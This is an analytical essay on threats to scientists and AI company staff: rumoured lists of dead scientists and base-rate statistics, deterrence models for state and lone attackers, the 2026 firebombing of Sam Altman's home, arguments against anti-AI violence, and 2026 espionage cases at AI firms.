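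A list like this starts with one or two striking cases, and people then search for others that resemble them. They will always find more if "scientist" can mean anyone who has worked near a laboratory. Tuquero (2026), in *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, examined 14 names from social media posts. They included a chemical biologist at the drug company Novartis, but also an administrative assistant, a construction foreman and a contractor who looked after property. One popular post claimed that nearly all of them had worked together, but there was no evidence of this.

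The date range was also inconsistent. The committee's account began in 2023, but the 14 names included a death in 2021. Burlison later raised his own count to 13. The list tended to grow because cases were added easily and rarely removed once solved. Loureiro's murder remained on it even though the authorities had named his killer months earlier.

Lawmakers also drew connections between the cases, pointing out that several of the missing had left their phones, keys or cars behind. According to Gioino, the committee stressed in its letters that McCasland and a missing rocket engineer had both worked on an Air Force research programme in the early 2000s. Axios found no evidence that they had worked together on any project. Fourteen people form 91 pairs, and many of these people had long careers in the same industry, so it would be surprising if no two had ever overlapped.

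A commentator quoted in International Business Times UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link* says that a real conspiracy would usually involve similar victims, similar jobs or a repeated method. This is a sensible test, and the differences between the cases remove the main reason for treating them as a group. But they don't rule out foul play, because a skilled intelligence service could vary its methods to avoid creating a pattern.

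### How many deaths to expect

Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* argues that the theory neglects the base rate, which is how often the same thing happens in the whole population. The science writer Mick West estimates that more than 700,000 people hold top-secret clearances in the American aerospace and nuclear sectors. About 9 in every 1,000 Americans die each year. At that rate, the expected number of deaths would be

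700,000 × 0.009 = 6,300 a year

This figure is too high, because the general population includes many very old people. Even at a quarter of the national rate, about 1,575 of these workers would die each year, or roughly 4,000 between Hicks's death in July 2023 and McCasland's disappearance in February 2026. West calculates that homicide and suicide alone would account for about 250 deaths over the period of the alleged pattern. The list also includes retired people and people who may never have held a clearance, so the relevant population was even larger.

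One objection is that some of the victims belonged to much smaller fields. Gioino notes that only a couple of hundred scientists specialise in finding, studying and deflecting asteroids. Hicks was one of them, and Grillmair, who worked on space telescopes, might have been another. In a field of 200 people, a death rate a quarter of the national one would mean 200 × 0.00225 = 0.45 deaths a year, or about 1.2 over the same period. The chance of two or more deaths is then about one in three. Among 100 fields of that size, about three would have four or more deaths by chance alone, and anyone who looked only at those three would find the deaths very suspicious.

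Given the base rate, the length of the list is no evidence of a campaign, but someone on it could still have been the victim of one. With an average of 1,575 deaths a year, chance alone would typically make the yearly total about 40 higher or lower. If a foreign state secretly killed ten of these workers in a year, the expected total would rise to only 1,585. That increase is too small to detect by counting deaths, so only evidence from individual cases could reveal the killings.

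Congressman James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the committee, gave a different reason for doubt. He said the United States has thousands of nuclear experts, so an adversary could not do much damage to its nuclear programme by targeting ten people. This argument applies only if the attacker wants to slow the programme, and it would be weaker for the smaller teams that build leading AI systems.

### Missing a real attack and blaming the wrong state

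A government that mistakes a killing for an accident will punish no one, and the attacker will learn that the method works. Officials who have just dismissed a foolish theory about dead scientists may be slower to investigate the next suspicious death, which would help an attacker even more.

Treating every odd death as an attack would be no safer. Suppose 1,600 people in sensitive jobs die in a year, two of them in covert killings, and reviewers flag 90 per cent of the killings and 1 per cent of the other deaths. They would flag about 1.8 killings and 16 other deaths. Because murder by a foreign state is so rare, only about one flagged case in ten would be an attack, even though the reviewers in this invented example are very good at their job.

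The government then has to decide how sure it must be before it retaliates. Let p be the probability that the suspected state committed the killing, G the gain from punishing a guilty state, mainly in discouraging further attacks, and W the harm from punishing an innocent one. Retaliation makes sense only if

p × G > (1 − p) × W

If G is 50 and W is 200, p must be above 0.8. An attacker that keeps the government's confidence at 0.7 will escape retaliation, even though the government thinks the attacker is probably guilty. But a government that retaliated whenever p reached 0.1 would usually punish a state that had done nothing. The threshold should be lower for milder responses. Extra protection for colleagues does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a government can offer it long before it has enough evidence for sanctions.

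W could be very large between the United States and China. Suppose that one of them secretly killed a researcher in revenge for a death that was really an accident. The other would see an unprovoked murder and might retaliate, which would seem to confirm the original suspicion. Both governments could then believe that the other had started the killing. NDTV has already combined the American and Chinese deaths into a single mystery in a headline about "20 scientists", and someone who believed in both lists could easily imagine that such an exchange had begun.

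False accusations also weaken assurance, because they suggest that restraint will not protect a state from blame. Comer's remarks about the "usual suspects" were a congressman's speculation, but foreign officials may find it hard to tell such speculation from the government's real view, especially when the FBI is investigating the same cases.

The physicist Zhang Shoucheng died in San Francisco in December 2018. He left a suicide note, but observers in both China and the United States suspected foul play, and one theory held that the Chinese government had murdered him to protect its spies. Zhang had founded an investment firm with ties to Beijing. American government reports had described the firm as a possible means for China to obtain technology, and the FBI had taken an interest in him. The Wire China's *Death of a Quantum Man* (2020) found no evidence that he or the firm had broken the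 law.

Governments can deliberately spread concern about a case. The newsletter Eye on Digital China describes how the Chinese foreign ministry publicised the case of a Chinese postdoctoral researcher overseas. State media repeated the ministry's statement, and the story quickly reached the top five searches on several Chinese platforms. Many stories of this kind begin with posts by friends or relatives, but this one came only through official channels. A government may have good reason to speak up for a citizen abroad, but once it has roused public anger, it may find it hard to accept an innocent explanation.

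Rumours that scientists are being murdered can have some of the same effects as real attacks, even if no attack has taken place. A scientist who believes that colleagues are being murdered may leave a sensitive field or refuse to travel. A rival state could encourage that fear by spreading the theory online, at almost no expense and with little risk of punishment.

### What better evidence would look like

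Independent post-mortems would help most if doctors performed them soon after a death. For a death like Feng's, investigators would also need to examine the vehicle and the road and speak to any witnesses. A post-mortem may show how someone died but not who was responsible. Some families will object to one or want to keep the results private. They should not have to release medical records to disprove a rumour, so investigators could share their conclusions with a small group of cleared officials and publish only whether they found signs of an attack, although this would not satisfy everyone.

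Shared case files would let investigators make comparisons that no local police force can make alone. A sheriff in New Mexico and a detective in Massachusetts may each see an ordinary case, while the FBI can check whether the same suspect, poison or foreign contact appears in both. The FBI should decide in advance which jobs and dates count, and record every death that fits, including the unremarkable ones. Otherwise it will rely on a list that other people compiled from cases that looked strange.

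The strongest evidence of a foreign operation would probably be non-medical evidence, such as an intercepted order, a payment to the killer or testimony from someone involved. This evidence can identify a sponsor as well as a cause of death, but governments often keep it secret.

A private channel between governments could let each side respond to a suspicion before the other makes an accusation. If a researcher died abroad, for example, their government could ask for the police file, propose a joint examination and warn that it was taking the case seriously. An innocent government would have good reason to cooperate, though it might refuse if the answers exposed unrelated secrets. A guilty one would probably lie, but it would have to answer specific questions, and the other side could check some of its answers against its own intelligence.

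## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and violence by individuals

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a suspect the same day. According to prosecutors, he was carrying a document in which he admitted the attack under his own name. The attack was therefore not covert, and no public evidence links it to a state or any other sponsor. It still matters for deterrence, because most of the threats that might restrain a state would have little effect on a person who expects arrest. Governments can also use private channels to calm suspicions about each other, but they have no such channel to an individual attacker.

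### The charges

The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reprints the Justice Department's account. The department alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw a firebomb at his home and fled. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either site.

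Officers say they found him with incendiary devices and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document allegedly called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join his movement. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college in Texas the same day.

Federal prosecutors charged the suspect with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm. The local U.S. attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

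The state charges are more serious. They include attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). In California, attempted murder carries up to nine years in prison, or life with the possibility of parole if prosecutors prove premeditation.

A public defender for the accused called the case "overcharged" and "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). On 5 May the accused pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*).

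His mental health came up at a hearing on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial. The defence was not seeking diversion at that point, but his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. There is no known conviction in either the state or the federal case.

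Police also searched for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend could have made it without knowing why he was in the city. But investigators have good reason to check, because Baliga and colleagues' model implies that if attacks by angry individuals become common, a state could more easily pass off its own attack as one of them.

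### Gunfire two days later, and threats to staff

Early on 12 April, someone apparently fired a gun near Altman's home. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) attributed its headline claim to police. But the police press release, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting* (San Francisco Police Department, 2026), refers only to "possible shots fired" and a car that had driven past a residence, and does not mention Altman. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no indication anyone had targeted his home.

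Police arrested two people in their twenties, booked them for negligent discharge and seized three firearms. That offence fits reckless shooting better than an attack on a house, which California law treats as a separate, more serious crime. The outcome of the case is not publicly known. On this evidence, the gunfire should not count as a second attack on Altman, although some later accounts list the two incidents together.

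Threats to other staff are better documented. In July, Ellis, Elinson and Li reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). On 15 April a man entered Anthropic's lobby with an envelope that had an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest.

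That incident is hard to classify because the man may have been making a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion, and the guard had to respond before knowing which. In a plainly menacing case from the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to mutilate employees' children as punishment for a theft he accused the company of committing. His complaint seems to have been personal rather than political, so more threats against AI companies do not necessarily mean more political violence.

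In November 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff there, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Fortune suggests that Altman may attract such hostility because he is the industry's most visible face. If so, individual attackers may choose targets for their fame rather than their technical importance, and being replaceable would do little to protect a chief executive.

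### Why the threat of prison may not be enough

An individual has no trade or diplomatic relations to lose, only liberty, reputation or life, and may no longer value those. The person who threw the firebomb was almost certain to be punished. Police had a suspect within hours, and American courts regularly impose long sentences for such crimes. The attack went ahead even though the chances of attribution and retaliation, a and r in the rule given earlier, were both near their maximum.

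Publicity helps to explain why. It can reward an attacker even if the attack fails, so it needs its own term, P:

s × B + P − K − a × r × C

Suppose that good security has reduced s, the chance of success, to 0.1. Let B be 100, K be 5, a be 0.95, r be 1 and C, the attacker's own estimate of the harm of prison, be 60. Without publicity, the attack is worth 10 − 5 − 57 = −52. If the attacker expects publicity worth 60 (P = 60), the attack is worth +8. More guards could lower that value by at most 10, by reducing s to zero. But if the attacker's own movement condemns the attack and P falls to 20, the value drops to −32.

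These numbers are based on the assumption that an attacker weighs risks and rewards. If the accused was psychotic, as the defence says, the threat of prison and the hope of admiration may not have influenced him in the usual way, but a locked door would still have stopped him. Prosecution can also protect people without deterring anyone, because a person in custody cannot attack again.

Harsh sentences may do more to deter sympathisers who are still undecided and have jobs or families to lose. The value of the domestic terrorism label is more doubtful. It would bring extra investigative effort, but someone who wants to start a movement might welcome the government describing a solitary crime as a political campaign.

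### Kaczynski's anonymous bombings

Some attackers want publicity but do not want to be identified. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, sent or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. His victims included computer scientists, and he also targeted geneticists and airline executives. He saw them as representatives of a technological society that he believed was destroying human freedom. The bombings were covert attacks because he hid his part in them.

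The FBI failed to identify Kaczynski for 17 years, despite one of the largest investigations in its history. He was eventually identified because he wanted an audience for his ideas. In 1995 he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper printed his long essay against industrial society, and The Washington Post published it that September. His brother recognised the ideas and phrasing and contacted the FBI through a lawyer. Officers arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and he later pleaded guilty and died in prison.

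Publishing the essay was risky because it gave a murderer what he had demanded and could have encouraged imitators, but it also let someone who knew him connect the bombings to his earlier writing. His brother hoped that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty, but they did, before agreeing to a life sentence in return for his guilty plea. People who followed the case may have concluded that reporting a relative could get him executed. Assurance therefore matters in dealing with individuals too, although here the potential informant needs it.

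Unlike Kaczynski, the suspect in the April 2026 attack apparently did not try to stay anonymous, and allegedly carried a confession and emailed it to a college. Another Kaczynski would probably find it harder to hide for so long, because investigators now have far more camera footage, phone data and DNA evidence than they had in 1978. But Kaczynski's published writing gave police the clue that solved his case, and they would not have that clue if a careful attacker published nothing.

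Kaczynski's campaign also failed by his own standard. It ruined lives and frightened many people who opened parcels at work, but computing grew enormously during those 17 years, and there is no good evidence that he slowed it.

### Barriers, friends and informants

Physical protection is the most dependable restraint on an individual, because it works even if the attacker fears nothing. The man accused of the April attack allegedly wanted to kill people at two sites, but no one was hurt. Luck may have helped, since a fire at a house can easily kill someone. Companies are spending more on physical protection, including millions of dollars to guard executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026).

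Companies also try to identify dangerous people in advance. The American Prospect says Anthropic routinely reports threats to police departments across the country and tracks particular people's worrying behaviour over time. It cites the Journal's finding that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. That suggests some attackers give warning signs, but it doesn't show how many of the people Anthropic tracked never did anything. A watch list that is too broad could also intimidate lawful critics. Anthropic has reported one man to police over something he told its chatbot, Claude.

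Friends and fellow activists often know more than a company can about a person who might become violent. Stop AI, an activist group founded in 2024, wants a ban on the development of artificial general intelligence. Its members have broken the law by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, which is far less serious than killing someone. One of the group's leaders said that a co-founder punched him in late 2025 in a dispute about how to run the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Fearing that he might attack OpenAI, Stop AI warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

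No attack followed, and the man was still missing in July 2026. Nobody knows whether the warning prevented violence or whether he ever intended any, and it would be unfair to treat him as a would-be killer based on other people's fears. But the group acted reasonably on what it knew, because silence could have led to deaths and a false alarm would only close an office for a day.

Stop AI had unusually good reasons to report him, because its members knew him personally and an attack by a co-founder would have destroyed the group's reputation. Police can get warnings about individuals from people who know them, but they rarely get warnings about state killings, because members of an intelligence service are supposed to keep its operations secret.

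However, it works only if the potential attacker belongs to a group. The accused in the April attack had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. That is a lawful opinion, which some eminent scientists share, and unlike a call for a particular person's death, it would have given a friend no reason to call the police. Groups may also find it harder to know their members as they grow. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* summarises a Journal account of young people who have left their careers to oppose AI through think tanks, nonprofits and street protests. Most of them have chosen lawful work, which gives them an alternative to violence and colleagues who might notice if something went wrong.

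### Does AI create the conditions for violence?

Most research on AI and terrorism concerns how terrorists might use AI. A 2026 theory from terrorism research instead considers how people's belief that AI has harmed them could lead them to violence, even if they have never used an AI system.

The theory distinguishes three kinds of grievance. Economic grievances concern lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and data centres' use of water and electricity. A second kind concerns governments, which may fail to regulate AI or may use it for surveillance and war. Fear of human extinction belongs in this second group because it involves a belief that governments will not act in time. Personal grievances include isolation and the suicide of a child who had become attached to a chatbot.

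These areas share an "accountability gap". When an algorithm rejects a claim for benefits, the person who loses the money may find no official who made the decision. They may then direct their blame at a more visible target, such as a chief executive or a building. AI also worsens the problem by changing workplaces faster than courts, unions or legislators can respond, and people may conclude that peaceful complaint is useless.

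Under the theory, grievance is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence, and most opposition to AI is legitimate. The theory does not predict how many attacks will occur. Earlier attacks lend it some support. From 2011 a Mexican extremist group attacked researchers in nanotechnology and computer science, and in 2020 people in Britain attacked about 90 mobile phone masts, many of them believing that 5G signals spread COVID-19. On 6 April 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

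But the April attack is a poor example of the accountability gap. The accused allegedly blamed the people who run and finance AI companies for a disaster they might cause in future, and named them. Animal-rights extremists likewise knew which scientists were doing the experiments they hated. The gap may explain why someone harmed by an algorithm attacks a stranger, but people also attack those whose responsibility is clear.

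Grievance is also little help in finding attackers. If 100 million Americans resent AI and five turn violent, only one resentful person in 20 million is an attacker. Mental illness further complicates the role of grievance. If psychosis drove the April attack, public anger about AI may have influenced the choice of target more than the decision to use violence.

The historical evidence that reform reduces such violence is also mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames within three months in 1811, are often cited as an example. Their attacks had largely ended by 1817, but Parliament did not pass the first effective factory law until 1833. The government responded to the attacks by sending troops, making frame-breaking punishable by death and hanging some of those involved, so repression may explain the decline better than reform. The sociologist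 Dieter Rucht found that governments that engaged early with opponents of nuclear power avoided the worst escalation, but governments may find it easier to talk to movements that are already peaceful.

The theory predicts that attackers may turn to less protected people if well-known executives become harder to reach. This is plausible for someone who hates the whole industry, and the accused allegedly went from Altman's home to the company's offices on the same day, but it is less plausible for someone obsessed with one person. Companies that guard only their leaders may shift some of the danger to their staff, but there have been too few attacks to tell how much.

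### The argument against violence within AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The prevailing view in the field is that violence against AI developers would be wrong and would make a catastrophe more likely. Some people in the field think AI could kill everyone, so an outsider might expect them to see such violence as self-defence.

The moral argument against killing AI developers holds whatever one predicts about AI. Developers have a right not to be murdered, and many joined AI companies hoping to make the technology safer. Self-defence normally requires an immediate threat and a response that would stop it. An engineer on the way to work poses no immediate threat, and nobody knows which engineer's work, if anyone's, would lead to disaster. A private person who kills because of a contested prediction also claims a power that no one else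 has agreed to give them.

One practical argument against killing AI developers is that others would continue their work. Several companies in at least two countries are building the most capable systems, and each has deputies and competitors ready to take over. A killing would also harm the people trying to slow these companies down. Politicians who had been willing to discuss regulation might avoid anyone associated with the attackers, and companies could use security as a reason to disclose less. Employees with doubts about safety might keep quiet for fear of being seen as sympathisers. International agreements would be harder to reach, because governments do not readily trust one another while their scientists fear for their lives.

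Someone might reply that when everyone's life is at stake, even a tiny chance of delay is worth taking. This is a mistake. Let S be the stakes, x the amount by which an attack lowers the chance of catastrophe by delaying AI, and y the amount by which it raises that chance through backlash and secrecy. The effect on the danger is then

S × (x − y)

If y is larger than x, the attack makes things worse, and raising S increases the harm. With S at 1,000, x at 0.001 and y at 0.01, the result is −9, and with S at 1,000,000 it is −9,000. Nobody can measure x or y precisely, but replaceability keeps x small, while the backlash could last for years. The moral objection would still apply even if x were larger than y.

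Violence against researchers has sometimes achieved part of its aim. Animal-rights extremists sent letter bombs and intimidated researchers' families, and they drove several scientists out of their field. They did not end animal research, however, and the attacks made it easier for opponents to portray peaceful campaigners as dangerous. A violent campaign against AI developers could likewise make individuals quit without stopping the companies that employ them.

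Rejection by the movement has the most effect on an attacker who wants its approval. When prominent AI critics condemn violence, such a person can see that an attack will make enemies of the people it was meant to inspire. Condemnation is less of a deterrent if another audience applauds the attack. In December 2024, about a week after a gunman killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. Approving of a killing in a survey is very different from committing one, but an isolated person may see such approval online and miss the condemnation.

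### Do warnings about AI share the blame?

After the April attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reported that Altman responded to a critical magazine profile with a blog post calling for calmer language about AI.

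Their argument is somewhat persuasive. A person who hears that a few companies are about to kill everyone, and that governments will not stop them, may conclude that someone has to act. Critics of the movement can also point to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban on advanced AI. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, and has rejected violence by individuals, but a careless or disturbed reader could miss the difference.

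The AI companies' own leaders have given similar warnings, however. In 2023 Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings incite violence, the companies share the responsibility. Many millions of people have heard the warnings, and almost none have attacked anyone. The warnings may also be true, and if they are, suppressing them would leave the public less able to deal with the danger.

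A warning about extinction leads to violence only if the listener also believes that an attack would reduce the danger and that killing someone for that purpose is acceptable. Most people in AI safety reject both beliefs. Speakers can still reduce the risk of misunderstanding by rejecting them explicitly in their warnings and by not calling named employees murderers.

Stop AI contacted the police about one of its own members in 2025. Activists may become reluctant to do this if officials and companies describe everyone who fears AI as a potential terrorist.

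## Spying on AI companies, and how it differs from violence

No public evidence connects the attack on Altman's home with a foreign state. In several other 2026 cases, authorities or security researchers suspected foreign states of secretly targeting people in and around the American AI industry, but mostly to get information. Governments usually respond far more mildly to spying than to violence. That difference is worth preserving, because a state that expects the same punishment for both has less reason to stop at spying.

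### Two cases from 2026 and the companies' response

On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco about nine days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, business plans and dealings with the government. Camera footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

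He faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge covers only the alleged recording, so prosecutors would not have to prove a theft or a foreign sponsor to win. Officials made the case sound bigger when they announced the arrest. The director of national intelligence said it showed why the United States had to win the "super intelligence race", and the local U.S. attorney spoke of people who try to steal American technology.

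Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested (The Hacker News, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge*, 2026). Prosecutors also said a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country after his arrest (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). He had planned to fly with them on a one-way ticket. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the ticket was prepaid (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

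The messages are better evidence of recruitment than of spying. A government that wants to hire an engineer has some reason to keep him out of prison, though it might also welcome whatever he could bring with him. Uren (2026), in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, calls the alleged method "almost comically amateur" and notes that its main component retails for $13.90. That is some evidence against the involvement of a trained intelligence officer, but weaker evidence against the involvement of a state, because states also use amateurs.

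The court has changed its mind once about whether to hold him. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ruled that there was a "significant" risk he would fail to appear, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bail the court set, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. The offer is weak evidence of espionage, because Saudi Arabia has paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes in the United States. It is better evidence of a flight risk, because a Saudi student in Oregon whose bail Saudi Arabia had paid disappeared in 2017, shortly before his manslaughter trial.

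On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay half the bond while three old friends guaranteed the rest. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly assumed their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)).

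The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. A judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer said he had complied with all the conditions of his release (Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026)). He has not been convicted of any crime.

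Whoever was responsible, hiding the recorder was intelligence collection and not a covert attack, because it injured nobody. It is still a borderline case because someone had to enter the room, whereas most spying on technology companies happens through computer networks, from another country. Someone who can enter the room could also get close to the people who use it, so security staff who find such a device have to consider both a leak and a possible danger to their colleagues.

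In the second case, which involved no physical access, the security firm Proofpoint reported in October that a group it calls TA419 had been impersonating well-known figures in American AI to steal email logins. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of the company's models. Later it invited experts to join a panel that did not exist. Proofpoint links TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). China has often denied American hacking allegations, and no one in the group is known to have been charged.

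TA419 approached fewer than ten people, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. The targets were therefore not AI developers in the sense used here. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers were more interested in how the United States makes policy than in its technology, so the operation looks like ordinary political espionage on a new subject.

The companies have responded to such threats by hiring former intelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the wider intelligence community, partly to watch for risks among its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, joined in August 2025, more than a year before the arrest, so the company was already worried about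 spies. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. Some of these applicants may only have wanted a salary, since American authorities say many North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false names do it to earn money for their government.

These measures address a weakness specialists had already identified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting of about fifty experts in July 2025. Participants worried that security at many leading AI companies was still closer to a university's or a start-up's than to that of an organisation guarding nationally sensitive technology. They were most concerned about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Better protection would mean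 stricter vetting and access controls, which participants acknowledged would be expensive and make work harder.

### What makes violence different

The clearest difference between spying and violence is that killing a researcher is irreversible, while a company can partly recover from spying. A company that discovers a hidden recorder can remove it, change its plans and carry on with the same people. It can't erase what a rival has heard or take back stolen weights once someone has copied them, but it still has its own copy and the ability to make something better.

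A researcher under surveillance can also keep supplying information, and the next conversation may be worth more than the last. The gains from spying can therefore accumulate, whereas killing the researcher produces no more information. Suppose a source supplies intelligence worth 2 units a month, on the scale used in the earlier examples, and has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month. The source will last 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months on average and supply 2 × 20 = 40 units.

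A state would risk losing this income if it turned to violence, because the victim might be the source, or the company might respond by tightening its security. The rule for when an attack pays then needs another deduction, I, for the intelligence the attacker expects to lose:

s × B − K − a × r × C − I > 0

In the version of the first example where the attacker hid well, the attack was worth +25. If the attack would also end the state's access to intelligence worth 40, its value falls to 25 − 40 = −15. If only half the intelligence is at risk, the attack is still worth +5. Successful spying can therefore deter a state from violence, but only if violence would put enough of the intelligence at risk.

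States tolerate spying much more readily than killing, largely because nearly all of them spy. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken personnel records on more than 21 million people from a government agency. Officials suspected the hackers of working for China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said one almost had to salute the Chinese for it, and that America would have done the same given the chance. It is hard to imagine an official speaking that way about the murder of scientists. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, but killing a foreign civilian breaches several rules (discussed later, with the laws on assassination).

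Spying is also harder to detect than an assassination, which can hide the sponsor but leaves a body. The victim of spying may never find out, and a government that does can keep quiet while it feeds the spy false information or works out what else has leaked. After a killing, relatives and journalists demand an explanation, and silence can look like weakness. A government therefore has more freedom to respond mildly to spying, even when it is angry.

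A government might respond proportionately to spying by expelling an intelligence officer, prosecuting an agent or publishing how an intrusion worked. Most governments would consider these responses inadequate for a proven killing, which could justify broad sanctions or a break in diplomatic relations and, in extreme circumstances, might lead to war. Spying seldom has such severe consequences, but it can do serious diplomatic damage. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a great-power summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later.

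AI could narrow the gap between how governments respond to spying and how they respond to violence. Several participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting wanted governments to treat the theft of model weights as a geopolitical risk. If a government believed that its best model gave it a decisive military advantage, it might consider the model's theft a greater loss to national security than the death of one of the model's developers. The death would still be morally worse for the developer and their family, but the government might retaliate harder for the theft.

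### Why states do not try to deter all spying

A government that threatened to punish all spying would be threatening others for something it does itself. It could hardly promise to stop its own spying in return, so its rivals would have little reason to cooperate. The threat would also be hard to believe, because spying is often discovered and punishing each case severely would wreck relations with much of the world, including some allies.

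Punishing spying and killing equally severely would also remove a reason to avoid violence. Suppose a government is certain to punish a state for spying with 200 units of harm, and would impose the same 200 units, only once, if the state also killed someone. The killing would add nothing to the punishment, so its value to the state in the first invented example would rise from −15 to 50 − 5 = +45. The solution, which economists who study crime call marginal deterrence, is to make the penalty rise with the harm, so that an offender always has something to lose by going further.

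Governments also benefit from some of the spying done on them, because a rival that can see what they are doing may be less afraid of a surprise. In their first treaties limiting nuclear arms, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. Satellites are less intrusive than a recorder in a private meeting, but the agreement shows that even rivals can agree to tolerate some kinds of spying.

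Governments mostly combine defence with prosecution. Defence is a form of deterrence by denial, and companies do most of it themselves. It can do harm if managers start treating foreign-born staff as suspects. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after critics argued that it had unfairly cast suspicion on scientists with links to China. AI companies recruit worldwide, and a skilled researcher who feels unwelcome may join a foreign rival, which would be a worse loss than many leaks.

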